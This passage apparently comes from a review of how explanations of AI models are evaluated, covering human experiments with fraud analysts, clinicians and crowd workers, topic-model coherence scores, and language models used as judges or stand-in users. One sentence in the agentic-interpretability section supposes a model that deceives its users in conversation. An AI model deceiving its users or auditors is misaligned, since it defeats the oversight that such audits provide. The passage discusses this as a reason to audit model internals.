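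In the simulation task, 183 people saw the plate's true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the decision task, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with explanations, 19 saw the recommendation alone and 18 had no help from the AI.

| Measure | Predicting the AI's answer | Deciding with the AI's help |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the similar plates | 62% | 37% |
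| Trusted the similar plates more | 58% | 35% |
| Correct when the AI erred, similar plates | 40% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI erred, ingredient list | 41% | 48% |

Preference and trust both reversed with the task, and the differences were statistically significant in each direction. Buçinca and colleagues repeated the two experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results. Accuracy in the simulation task did not indicate that similar plates would help people catch the AI's errors. In the decision task, people preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, although they accepted more bad advice with them.

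The preferences from the simulation task did point to the explanation that later worked better, but with only two explanations, that would happen half the time by chance.

Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to mental effort. The simulation task forces people to study the explanation because they need it to predict the AI's answer, and they favour whichever explanation is easier to follow. People who only have to judge a plate can skip the explanation and accept the recommendation. Participants in the simulation task had rated the ingredient lists as more demanding, so people making their own decisions may have been more likely to skip them.

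An accidental finding fits this account. The researchers asked 11 people to do the decision task while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar plates, as in the simulation task. Talking about the explanations may have made them pay attention. But most were graduate students rather than crowd workers, which could also explain the difference.

The decision task was not very realistic either, since participants didn't have to eat the food or plan a diet. Its evidence that explanations help is also limited. People with explanations were right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for those who saw only the AI's recommendation, but the recommendation-only group had just 19 members, and the statistical test treated all their answers as independent. Even with explanations, people did no better than the AI, which was right 75% of the time.

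### Two studies with the same fraud analysts

Two studies at a large online retailer came much closer to real use and still reached different conclusions. The retailer's model scores each payment for fraud risk. Software approves low-risk payments and rejects high-risk ones, and human analysts decide most of the cases in between.

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, had three professional analysts review 1,300 real payments from this uncertain range. The analysts at first saw only the details of the payment, then also the model's score, and finally an explanation as well. The explanation listed the six features that had contributed most to the score, in red if they raised the risk and in green if they lowered it. It came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, which is designed for models built from decision trees.

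The score cut the analysts' time per payment from 60 seconds to 45, but it also lowered their accuracy from 62% to 51%. Explanations brought accuracy back up to between 57% and 60%.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same three analysts and changed several parts of the design:

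- About 15% of the payments were fraudulent, as in the retailer's real review queue. In the first study it was about half.
- Analysts could pass a suspicious payment to a senior colleague, as they can at work, instead of having to approve or reject it.
- The main measure was money lost through wrong decisions, not accuracy.
- Two extra conditions showed fake explanations. One listed features at random, and the other listed irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp.
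- Each condition had 500 payments instead of 200 or 300.

They call the money measure percent dollar regret. Blocking a good order costs the retailer 0.8 times its value, because the customer may not try again and may not come back. Letting a fraud through costs three times its value, and a good order is worth four times its value once future purchases count. The regret is therefore

(0.8 × value of good orders blocked + 3 × value of frauds approved) / (4 × value of all good orders)

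For example, a retailer might receive five orders of $100, one of them fraudulent. The most the retailer could earn is $1,600. An analyst who stops the fraud but also blocks one good order loses $80, a regret of 5%. An analyst who approves everything also makes one mistake in five, and so has the same accuracy, but loses $300, a regret of about 19%.

The table compares the two studies. Its second column is a recalculation that applies the analysts' rates of missed fraud and false alarms from the first study to a queue with 15% fraud.

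| What analysts saw | First study, accuracy | First study at 15% fraud | Second study, accuracy | Second study, seconds | Second study, regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 62.0% | 77.0% | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 72.1% | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| Score and LIME | 58.6% | 80.5% | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 78.1% | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
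| Score and SHAP | 59.7% | 79.5% | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| Score and random features | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| Score and irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

In the second study, the score made analysts faster and more accurate. Adding explanations to the score slowed them down and did not significantly improve their accuracy or regret. The real explanations did no better than the fake ones, which suggests that the analysts gained little from the explanations' content.

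The proportion of fraudulent payments explains part of the contrast, even if the analysts' behaviour did not change. The explanations in the first study were associated with fewer false alarms, which matter more when most payments are legitimate. At 15% fraud, all three explanation methods do better than the payment details alone, which had looked best in the original sample. Balancing the classes, as Hase and Bansal and many others do for good reasons, can therefore change which condition performs best.

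Accuracy is a poor measure in either case. When 15% of payments are fraudulent, someone who approved every payment would be right 85% of the time, which is better than any result in the table. In the second study, LIME had both the highest accuracy and the highest regret, although its regret did not differ significantly from that of the score alone.

Amarasinghe and colleagues conclude that seemingly small design choices can change the result. The two studies support this, but we can't tell which choice mattered because Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several at once. Chance may also have contributed to the difference. When the first study's results are recalculated for 15% fraud, a rough test that treats reviews as independent gives a *p*-value of about 0.05 for the change in the score's effect and about 0.08 for the change in the explanations' effect. Amarasinghe and colleagues also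 overstate the contrast by writing that the earlier study found a statistically significant gain in accuracy from explanations, whereas Jesus and colleagues report that the gain over the score alone was not significant.

The order of the conditions is a problem in both studies. The analysts always started with the payment details, then got the score and finally the explanations, so practice could explain part of their increase in speed. In the second study, they saw SHAP explanations first and fake ones last. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that by then the analysts had learned to ignore explanations. If so, the fake explanations may have looked less harmful than they would have at the start.

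The analysts were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and of 36% with LIME. They were less confident with the fake explanations than with the real ones, so they could tell the two apart. But they did not escalate fewer payments or make better decisions with the real explanations. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues later found the same pattern.

Interviews after the experiment suggest why. One analyst stopped using explanations that made no sense, while another read and double-checked them, which took time. The analysts wanted to see how accurate the explanations had been on earlier payments, and one wanted all the important information in a single window to avoid scrolling. A better attribution method would not meet these requests, which concern the interface and the explanations' past accuracy.

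### Experiments with clinicians

Testing professionals on real records does not help much if the experiment lacks the right comparison. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite a study in which five anaesthetists used a model with SHAP explanations to judge the risk that patients would run short of oxygen during surgery. The doctors did better with the system than without it, but nobody tested the model's risk estimate without the explanations, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

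In a randomised experiment published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues varied whether clinicians saw explanations alongside an AI's predictions. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of the clinicians saw predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone.

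The researchers also made some of the AI's predictions systematically biased. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that accuracy rose by 4.4% over the clinicians' baseline with the standard model and its explanations, and fell by 11.3% with the biased predictions. Explanations did not reduce that harm. The 4.4% combines the effects of the prediction and the explanation, so it does not show how much the explanation added.

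This matters because people often defend explanations as a safeguard, expecting that a doctor who sees why the model reached a diagnosis will notice when the reason is bad. According to Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour thinks the remedy is better tools for explaining a model's decisions to clinicians. But the fraud analysts' experience suggests that better explanations may not be enough if people can recognise a bad one and still make the same decision.

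A newer review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment that separates the effect of an AI's prediction from that of its explanation. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans without AI, then with an AI prediction, and then with the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with both. The prediction improved accuracy significantly, but adding the heatmap did not significantly improve it further. With 875 readings per condition, the heatmap's gain amounts to about seven more correct answers. The heatmap always came last, so this gain could be due to seeing the scan again.

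Some studies do report positive results. One is *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, but its experiment included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so it is open to the same objection as Lai and Tan's result. In the food experiment, people did about equally well with both explanations when the AI was right (78% and 81%), and the difference appeared only when it was wrong.

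Fake explanations are another useful control in medicine. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* tested a system that recommends insulin doses. In 10 cases, the researchers created a fake explanation by shuffling the features and their contributions. They had experts check that it did not match a rare but plausible patient, then showed it to clinicians without telling them it was faulty.

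### When the explanation is a conversation

In all these experiments, the researcher could fix the explanation in advance and show it to everyone. This isn't possible when people ask a language model to explain itself and then ask follow-up questions. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose methods in which the model actively helps a person understand it over several turns. The model estimates what the user knows and adapts its explanations to fit.

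They call the resulting problem "human-entangled-in-the-loop". In a conversation, an analyst's reaction to an explanation changes the explanation, which did not happen in the fraud studies. Two analysts might ask about the same rejected payment. One asks about the delivery address and learns that the model has linked it to earlier fraud. The other asks about the customer's device and learns that it is new. If the first analyst then makes better decisions, the reason could be the model's answer or the analyst's choice of question, so a researcher could not attribute the score to a single explanation.

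Repeating the experiment is also harder. Even colleagues with the same training may prefer different kinds of explanation, and language models can give substantially different answers to slightly different wording. Small differences early in a conversation can greatly change the rest of it. Fixing the model's random choices would not remove this variation, because people would still phrase their questions differently.

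Kim and colleagues therefore propose scoring what people can do after the conversation. If the aim is to learn something about the model, the test can be a form of simulation. For example, a user might learn from talking to a model that it rates flowery answers higher. The researcher then shows the user new answers and records how often the user correctly predicts the model's verdict.

This needs a model that can supply the correct answers. When the model cannot, the researcher has to measure success at another task. For example, if a player has learned an unfamiliar strategy from a chess program, the player's rating should improve.

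Users may instead want to change the model. Someone might learn from a conversation that a coding assistant does not understand a company's software, and add documentation to the assistant's instructions. The score is then how much the assistant's work improves. Kim and colleagues concede that this may measure only the model's improvement, and that other methods might improve the model without anyone understanding it better.

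Researchers can still compare such a system with a fixed explanation by randomly assigning people to a conversation or a written report and giving everyone the same test afterwards. The result would apply to the whole system as used by those people. It would not show which answers helped, and it might not hold after the developer updates the model. Kim and colleagues suggest having the model end with a summary that other people could check. But a summary can be accurate even if the user misunderstood the conversation.

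They also value human understanding of AI for its own sake, so that people can keep up with increasingly capable systems, rather than for what people can do with it. Evaluation in use is still necessary, but for a different reason. Nobody can measure a person's mental picture directly, so they treat performance on tasks as a proxy. A user who performs no better may still have gained understanding that the test does not capture.

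To audit a model that might deceive its users, they recommend examining its internals instead, because a conversation depends on the model's cooperation and may miss important behaviour.

Kim and colleagues support their proposal with argument and hypothetical examples, not user data. They expect language models to serve as inexpensive stand-ins for users during development. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) already uses language models as readers in its interpretability tests, but does not establish how well the scores reflect interpretability for people.

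### What realism costs

The retailer had only three analysts available for this work, and all took part. That was too few to assign analysts to different conditions at random, so Amarasinghe and colleagues randomised the payments instead. They could compare conditions for these three analysts, but could not estimate how much the results would vary among other analysts or test whether beginners benefit more from explanations than experts do.

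The study could also have missed a useful effect. With 500 payments per condition and accuracy of about 82%, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 6 percentage points, and less chance of detecting a smaller one. Detecting a difference of 2 points would take about 4,600 payments per condition, or about 540 hours of work across all seven conditions at a minute per payment. These estimates assume that reviews by the same analyst are independent, which is optimistic. The result is good evidence against a large benefit from these explanations, but it does not rule out a small one, which could be worth a lot of money to a retailer that reviews thousands of payments.

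Another limit is that the experiment gave analysts no feedback on their decisions. At work, they regularly hear which decisions were wrong, and over time they might learn when an explanation deserves attention. The experiment therefore measured how explanations work for people who are new to them. One analyst also found the experiment less stressful than the job because there were fewer payments to review.

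Even a well-run test applies most directly to the setting where it took place. The analysts saw only payments that the model was uncertain about, where its explanations may have been of little help. All three methods produced lists of features, so the result does not extend to changed examples or to models simple enough to read. The cost of errors came from one retailer, and the researchers settled on the figures after the experiment. They assumed that half of the customers whose good orders were blocked would abandon the purchase, because they could not determine the true share from the data. Another retailer would need different figures, and even this one changes its priorities during busy seasons such as Black Friday.

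Researchers who want more participants usually have to simplify something. Jabbour and colleagues reached 457 clinicians by using written cases, which have no patient to examine and in which a wrong diagnosis harms no one. The review of medical imaging rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. The one it describes as the most rigorous compared three explanation methods with 118 participants, who were not clinicians.

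Some kinds of realism are much cheaper than others. A researcher can include the AI's mistakes, use the true proportion of each class, weight errors by their seriousness and test the prediction without an explanation, all without recruiting experts. Buçinca and colleagues asked 113 crowd workers for a decision about the food, leaving them free to choose whether to read the explanation. Each worker was paid $5, or $565 in total. This was enough to reverse the preferences from the simulation task, though a study like this could not have shown whether fraud analysts wanted fewer windows to scroll through.

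## When can an automated measure stand in for people?

Professionals rarely have time to test every version of an explanation method, and even a $565 experiment with crowd workers is too slow to repeat after each change to the code. An automated measure could stand in for both groups if it reliably predicted how they would respond. Few of the metrics discussed so far were designed to make such predictions. Their inventors started with an idea of what makes an explanation good, and other researchers later compared the scores with people's results. Some researchers have instead started with a result from a human experiment, built a measure to predict it, and then checked the predictions.

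### Topic models and the odd word out

The longest record of trying to use an automated measure in place of people comes from topic models, programs that find the themes in a large collection of documents. A topic model represents each theme as a list of words with probabilities, and users read the most probable words to work out what the theme is. A list that begins "storm, hurricane, cyclone" is easy to label. Topic models don't explain another model's predictions, but they are useful only if people understand their output, so their developers also need to measure understanding.

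Developers first scored topic models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the words of documents it has not seen. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) recounts how Chang and colleagues devised a task called word intrusion in 2009. Participants see a topic's top words with one word from another topic mixed in, and pick the word that does not belong. The intruder is easy to spot in a coherent topic, such as "album" among "storm, hurricane, cyclone, tropical", and hard to spot in a muddled one. Chang and colleagues found that models that predicted better tended to have topics that people understood less well.

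Lau and colleagues (2014) then looked for a computed score that would agree with people. They found several that rose with success at word intrusion and with people's ratings, particularly when averaged over all of a model's topics. The one that became standard is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which measures how much more often two words appear near each other than they would by chance:

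NPMI(*a*, *b*) = log [ *P*(*a*, *b*) / ( *P*(*a*) *P*(*b*) ) ] / ( −log *P*(*a*, *b*) )

Suppose "storm" occurs in 1% of ten-word stretches of text, "hurricane" in 0.5%, and both together in 0.2%. By chance, they would appear together in 0.005% of stretches, so they do so 40 times as often as chance predicts. The NPMI is the natural log of that ratio (3.69) divided by the negative log of the probability that both words occur (6.21), or about 0.59. Words that occur together as often as chance predicts score 0, and words that always occur together score 1. A topic's score combines the values for all pairs of its top words.

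Developers stopped asking people to evaluate topics once they had an apparently validated score. Hoyle and colleagues examined 40 papers that introduced topic models based on neural networks. All 40 claimed more coherent topics than earlier models, but none included a systematic human evaluation. About three-quarters did not state which texts they had used to count how often words occur together, although that choice affects how well the score agrees with human judgments.

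Lau and colleagues had checked their scores on older statistical models, and some newer neural models scored far above the range in their data. These high scores were also suspect because neural models often use numerical representations of words that are closely related to the co-occurrence statistics behind NPMI, so a model could score well without making its topics any clearer to a reader.

To test this, Hoyle and colleagues compared one older model with two neural ones on Wikipedia and New York Times articles. Each model produced 50 topics per collection, and at least 15 crowd workers judged each topic selected for the human tasks. D-VAE, one of the neural models, scored clearly highest on NPMI, and the older model came second. The models' results on the human tasks were much closer together and depended on the task, with D-VAE doing better on word intrusion and the older model doing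 better on ratings.

Across individual topics, the automated scores still correlated with people's judgements, but the correlations, which ranged from 0.17 to 0.48 depending on the variant and the task, were too weak for choosing a model. Hoyle and colleagues repeatedly drew two random sets of 50 topics and treated them as the output of two competing models. When NPMI differed significantly between the sets, people's results did not confirm the difference in 31% to 48% of cases. Even the best automated score produced such false positives about a fifth of the time.

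One cause was obscure vocabulary. Participants knew the words in more than 90% of cases for the other two models but only about 70% for D-VAE. Its topic "inc 6mo earns otc rev qtr" had one of the highest NPMI scores but an average rating of 1.6 out of 3. The abbreviations often appear together in financial news, but few crowd workers could have known that.

This could reflect a problem with the crowd workers as much as with the score. Only 23% of them found the intruder in a topic that contained "bedroom", "bath", "taxes" and "broker", which people who read property listings would recognise. Topic models mostly serve people who know their documents well, and a financial historian might rate D-VAE's topic highly. But unfamiliarity isn't the whole explanation, because when Hoyle and colleagues removed answers from people who did not know the words, automated scores still exaggerated the differences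 between models. They conclude that the human tasks need rethinking too.

The measure's agreement with people in 2014 was therefore weak evidence that it would agree with them about the models of 2021. Part of the original agreement may also have been luck, because the earlier studies had eight people per topic and Hoyle and colleagues calculate that a reliable comparison needs at least 15. Their correlations pool topics from old and new models, so they don't show how much of the weaker agreement is due to the neural models. Whatever the cause, a developer who relied on the old validation would have been wrong, and only a new human experiment could reveal the error.

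### A score that imitates the participant

A more successful substitute comes from research on single units in image networks, such as a neuron or a channel of a layer. Researchers often explain a unit by showing the images that activate it most and least. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) argues that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions can define interpretability, so researchers should tie any index of it to measured human judgements.

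*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) supplied the earlier human measurements, using a forced-choice task modeled on psychophysics experiments. Participants studied a unit's explanatory images, then saw two new ones and picked the one that activated the unit strongly. About 30 people judged each unit, and its human score was the share of correct answers. The experiment cost at least $12,000 and covered 767 units from nine networks, a tiny fraction of the total.

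Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the participants with a program in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024). It makes the same choice from the same pictures, using a similarity function called DreamSim that its developers had tuned to human judgements of which images look alike. Let *E*⁺ and *E*⁻ be the images that activate the unit most and least, *q*⁺ and *q*⁻ the two new images, and *s*(*q*, *E*) the average similarity of an image to a set. The estimated probability of choosing correctly is

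*p* = σ( α × { [*s*(*q*⁺, *E*⁺) − *s*(*q*⁺, *E*⁻)] − [*s*(*q*⁻, *E*⁺) − *s*(*q*⁻, *E*⁻)] } )

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability, and α sets how strongly the probability responds to differences in similarity. In an invented example, the strongly activating image has similarities of 0.6 and 0.4 to the two sets, and the weakly activating one 0.3 and 0.4. The first difference is 0.2 and the second is −0.1, so the quantity in braces is 0.3. With α set to 5, *p* is about 0.82. The Machine Interpretability Score is the average of *p* over 20 such choices.

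The researchers fitted only α to the human answers, using 5% of the units. The machine and human scores correlated at 0.98 when averaged over each network and at 0.80 for individual units. With only 30 answers per unit, the human scores are so noisy that even a perfect predictor would have reached a correlation of only about 0.82. Dividing 0.80 by 0.82 suggests an underlying correlation of about 0.98 for individual units too.

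Zimmermann and colleagues then made predictions about units nobody had tested. In each of two networks, they selected the 42 units with the highest machine scores and the 42 with the lowest, and recruited 236 people on Mechanical Turk. As predicted, people did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with earlier results for randomly chosen units in between. The correlation in the new data was 0.85, though testing only the extremes tends to inflate a correlation. The order of the three groups does not depend on that figure.

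This measure succeeded where the deletion score failed for two reasons. It reproduces the steps of the human task, while the deletion score involves no human task. Also, the only human ability the measure has to imitate is judging whether pictures look alike, and DreamSim's developers had plenty of human data on that.

A score that predicts the matching task almost perfectly may still be a poor guide to whether an engineer could use the explanations to find a fault, because people can match a unit's pictures without knowing what the unit contributes to the network's decisions. Even an untrained network scored above chance, apparently because many of its units respond to simple colours, which are easy to match. One trained network's average score peaked at about 0.93 after the first pass through the data, then fell as the network became more accurate. The researchers suspect that simple detectors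 gave way to more complex ones.

The low cost allowed Zimmermann and colleagues to score more than 70 million units in 835 networks, which would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants. They found that more accurate networks tended to have less interpretable units, with a correlation of −0.54. That finding depends on the machine score matching human judgments in more than 800 networks whose units people had not judged. The wide validation makes this plausible, but testing a few dozen units from the most unusual of those networks with people would make the finding much safer.

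### Five methods for describing neurons

Other methods describe a neuron in words, such as "lizard". A good description should fit the neuron's behaviour on all images, but earlier human studies usually asked people only whether it matched the images that activated the neuron most. A description can pass that test even if many other pictures of lizards leave the neuron inactive. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) instead measures the correlation between the neuron's activation and the presence of the described thing across a whole image collection.

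The calculation requires labels showing which images contain a lizard. The automated version uses SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a text fits an image. Having three crowd workers label every image would cost about $600 per description. The researchers instead showed workers only 90 images per description, with two people judging each image. They favoured images that would affect the correlation most, and weighted the answers to correct for this selection. Evaluating 1,000 pairs of a neuron and a description, from five methods applied to 100 neurons in each of two networks, cost $720 in total.

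The table shows the average correlation for each method. The human columns come from the analysis in which SigLIP did not influence how the researchers combined the workers' answers.

| Method | ResNet-50, SigLIP | ResNet-50, people | ViT, SigLIP | ViT, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.241 | 0.178 | 0.297 | 0.151 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.150 | 0.185 | 0.123 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.126 | 0.134 | 0.077 |
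| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | 0.158 | 0.105 | 0.067 |
| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.122 | 0.150 | 0.094 |

Oikarinen and colleagues write that the order of the methods remained stable. For ViT, a transformer network, it was identical, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. For ResNet-50, the best and worst methods were the same, but Describe-and-Dissect rose from fourth place to second. Its human score is so close to CLIP-Dissect's that sampling error could explain their order.

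All but one of the correlations fell when people did the labelling instead of SigLIP, and the correlation for Linear Explanations on ViT halved. The researchers suggest that workers' mistakes may be the reason, since workers got about 13% of labels wrong in a pilot test. If those mistakes affect every method alike, the ranking would stay the same, so SigLIP could still be used to rank methods. But it would be a bad way to decide whether a description meets a fixed standard, such as a correlation of 0.2.

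The human check was not fully independent of the score it was checking. SigLIP helped select both the five methods and the images that workers saw. The weighting should correct for the choice of images, but not for the choice of methods, because a method that people liked and SigLIP scored poorly would never have reached the crowd workers. The version of Linear Explanations in the table also learned its descriptions from SigLIP's labels, which could have given it an unfair advantage in the automated ranking. People ranked it first too, so the shared use of SigLIP does not fully explain its lead.

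The workers in this study only identified what was in the images. They did not use the descriptions for anything or say whether they helped them understand the network. SigLIP therefore replaced people only as labellers. That saves a lot of work, but an engineer might learn nothing new from the label "lizard", even if it is accurate.

### Learning from human ratings

Developers can also train a program to predict people's opinions of an explanation. Kazmierczak and colleagues built PASTA, a metric trained on their annotators' ratings to imitate human preferences. But PASTA can learn only from the explanations and questions in its training data, so ratings of heatmaps on photographs give it no examples of how people judge a bar chart about a loan.

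Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, give some idea of how difficult such predictions can be. Their model estimated the probability that a football shot would lead to a goal. Participants recruited for their knowledge of the sport saw the players' positions, the model's estimate, and arrows showing how much each feature, such as distance to the goal, raised or lowered that estimate. They then rated how much they agreed with the explanation. The study collected five ratings for each of 1,050 explanations.

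The researchers adapted PASTA to this kind of data by removing its image-processing component and training its scoring component on the new ratings. They measured how often a randomly chosen good explanation scored higher than a randomly chosen bad one. The adapted scorer reached 0.53, where guessing gives 0.50. Their own method, REX, which also uses automated estimates of faithfulness and stability, reached 0.64.

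This is an unfair test of PASTA itself, which was built for images and lost a major component in the adaptation. But REX was trained on ratings of the same type of explanation by the same group of people, and it would still put more than a third of pairs of such explanations in the wrong order. Stradiotti and colleagues had also removed the explanations on which annotators disagreed most, which should have made the task easier.

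More ratings might improve these predictions without making them more useful. A fan may disagree with an explanation because the model relied on something a fan would ignore, and a metric trained on that answer learns to penalise an accurate explanation. A trained metric could also speed up the drift towards persuasive explanations that Herman feared, because developers could optimise for it automatically. Training the metric on people's success at a task would avoid some of these problems, but each answer takes longer to collect.

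### Programs that do the user's task

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* evaluates explanations without relying on people's opinions. The researcher trains a program on the information a participant would see, including the explanation, and tests whether it can do the participant's task. In the tennis-racket example, the program would learn, in place of the data scientist, to tell faulty detectors from sound ones by their heatmaps. If it does much better with one type of heatmap than with another, the first type contains more usable information about the fault.

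However, a program may be able to use explanations that a person cannot. Suppose the faulty detectors produce heatmaps whose values are all 1% higher. A program could learn to detect the fault from that difference, although nobody could see it on a screen. The program also processes every explanation in full, while some of the fraud analysts stopped reading theirs, so an automated test could show a benefit that would never appear at work.

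A poor result is more informative, but it isn't conclusive either. If a capable program with plenty of training data can't find the fault in the heatmaps, they may not contain the information, and a developer could reasonably drop the method before paying for a human study. But a person has background knowledge that the program may lack. A data scientist who sees the heatmap highlight the player's face understands at once what is wrong, without having seen a hundred other detectors.

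Chen and colleagues distinguish evaluating a method on a specific use from optimising it for that use. They point out that researchers can test whether explanations expose a certain type of bug, in a real or simulated experiment, without knowing how to design explanations that do. Simulated users could help with optimisation by letting researchers test many designs without recruiting participants for each one. But as with any other score used to choose designs, the selected designs might suit the program rather than people.

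### Language models as judges and users

A language model needs no training for each new task, and many researchers already use one to evaluate explanations. In *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed nine people who develop or evaluate AI systems, three of whom had evaluated only related outputs such as translations or summaries. The five who worked at large technology companies said that automated judges were almost always their default for free text, because human annotation was too slow for anything but long-term research. The academics were more willing to use human annotators. One professor's group usually collects human annotations for a small part of the data and compares them with the automated scores for the rest.

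Several of the nine did not know how far to trust the scores. One would trust a score "if the score is aligned with my judgment", which is a natural check but makes one person's opinion the standard. The study's visual fidelity metric illustrates the problem. A program turns each claim an explanation makes about an image into a question, and a second model answers it from the image. If the second model confirms three of four claims, the score is 0.75. The fourth claim may be false, or the model may have missed a small object. Hossain and colleagues built an interface that shows the evidence behind each score, and 16 researchers and practitioners found more suspicious cases with it than with a spreadsheet.

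*AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language-model judges agree with people on five kinds of output, none of which was an explanation of a model. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. One language model reached 0.33 for the helpfulness of chatbot answers but only 0.03 for whether programmers accepted a suggested edit. Leaving ties aside, the judge and the people ordered about 67% of pairs the same way for helpfulness and 51% for edits, which is barely better than chance.

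Ryan and colleagues get better agreement with people by generating many criteria for a task and weighting them to fit fewer than 100 human ratings. With one underlying language model, this method beat every alternative on all five tasks, with agreement values between 0.15 and 0.38. With another model, the value for travel plans was −0.03 instead of 0.37, although both figures are uncertain because there were few plans. A research group that switches to a newer judge should therefore check it against people again, even if the explanations haven't changed.

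They also describe two checks that require no further ratings. The first is to make an output deliberately worse and see whether its score falls. For example, a researcher could swap the labels on a feature chart. The second is to reword an output without changing its quality, such as by replacing words in a written explanation with synonyms, and see whether the score stays the same. A judge that fails either check is unsuitable, but passing both does not establish that it agrees with people.

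Better evidence that a language model can stand in for people comes from research on topic models. *ProxAnn* (Hoyle and Boyd-Graber, 2025) replaced word intrusion with a task closer to what users of topic models do. An annotator reads several documents that a topic model has grouped together, infers the category they share, and decides whether other documents belong to it. Crowd workers and language models both did this for a varied set of topic models on two document collections. The best language models were statistically indistinguishable from a human annotator.

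The comparison is with one annotator, who may be a noisy judge, and failing to find a difference does not prove that none exists. But Hoyle and Boyd-Graber designed a human task around real use before looking for a substitute, whereas the developers who adopted NPMI had a score that still needed to be justified.

Language models are well suited to sorting documents into categories, because knowing more than the participants is hardly a disadvantage. But that extra knowledge can be a disadvantage when testing explanations. A simulated user who is supposed to learn from an explanation may already know the answer, as happened in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* when the language models labelled the film reviews themselves. Simulated users also don't tire of reading long explanations over a working day, as people do. Explanations helped both the language-model observers in Mayne and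 colleagues' study and the people in Hong and Roth's, but these were different experiments and don't show that language models and people would rank explanation methods alike.

### Combining a small human sample with automated scores

The professor's approach in the interviews can correct an automated judge's results as well as show whether to trust them. Suppose the judge accepts 70% of 10,000 explanations. On a random sample of 200, it accepts 72% and people accept 60%, so its acceptance rate is 12 percentage points too high. Subtracting this from the 70% gives a corrected estimate of 58%.

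The gain in precision depends on how often the judge and the people disagree about individual explanations. If they disagree on 20% of the sample, with the judge accepting 16% that people reject and rejecting 4% that people accept, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points. About 260 human ratings would give the same margin without a judge, so the automated scores add very little to the 200 human ratings. If the judge and the people disagree on only 5%, with the two kinds of disagreement at 4% and 1% respectively, the margin falls to about 3 points, which would take almost 1,000 human ratings without a judge.

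When the aim is to compare methods, people have to evaluate a sample of explanations from each one. If an automated judge scores fluent paragraphs 12 points too high and bar charts 2 points too high, the paragraphs gain a false advantage of 10 points. Subtracting 12 points from both scores would leave that advantage in place. If the human evaluation measures only whether people like an explanation, the correction will only make the score a better estimate of how much people like it.

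### What a substitute has to match

First, the people in the validation study must have done the task that matters. A measure that predicts human ratings has the same weaknesses as the ratings, and one that predicts performance on a simplified task may not do so in real use. Sometimes there is no suitable human result to predict. The fraud analysts made no better decisions with any of the explanations, so no one can tell from their data which metric would have identified a helpful one.

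If an automated score is used to choose between methods, it must also agree with people about how the methods compare overall. NPMI correlated with people's judgements of individual topics but exaggerated the differences between models. The Machine Interpretability Score agreed with people both on individual items and on averages, which were compared across 14 combinations of network and experimental setting. The study of neuron descriptions compared five methods, which is close to the minimum for a meaningful ranking. The methods compared should include some that the automated score rates badly.

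How closely a metric must agree with human results depends on the decision. Suppose a metric correlates with usefulness at 0.6 across methods, and both follow a normal distribution. If one method scores a standard deviation above another, it will be more useful about 70% of the time. If the gap is three standard deviations, the figure is about 94%. A developer could safely use such a metric to discard methods that score far below the others, but should leave the choice between the last few to people.

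Validation also covers only the kinds of model, explanation and user studied. A new type of network, a change from heatmaps to text, or an update to the language model that acts as judge can each stop the measure from matching human results. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommended evaluation without people once experiments had validated a measure. The history of NPMI suggests that any such validation should state its date and the models tested.

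An automated metric is least reliable as a substitute for people when it is used for optimisation, because optimisation selects the cases with the highest scores. Suppose researchers validate a metric against people on 20 methods, and a developer then uses it to pick the best of 1,000 variants. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of the 20 will be about 1.9 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of the 1,000 about 3.2. The chosen variant will therefore score well above every method used in the validation. Its score is also more likely than an average variant's to come partly from a quirk of the metric.

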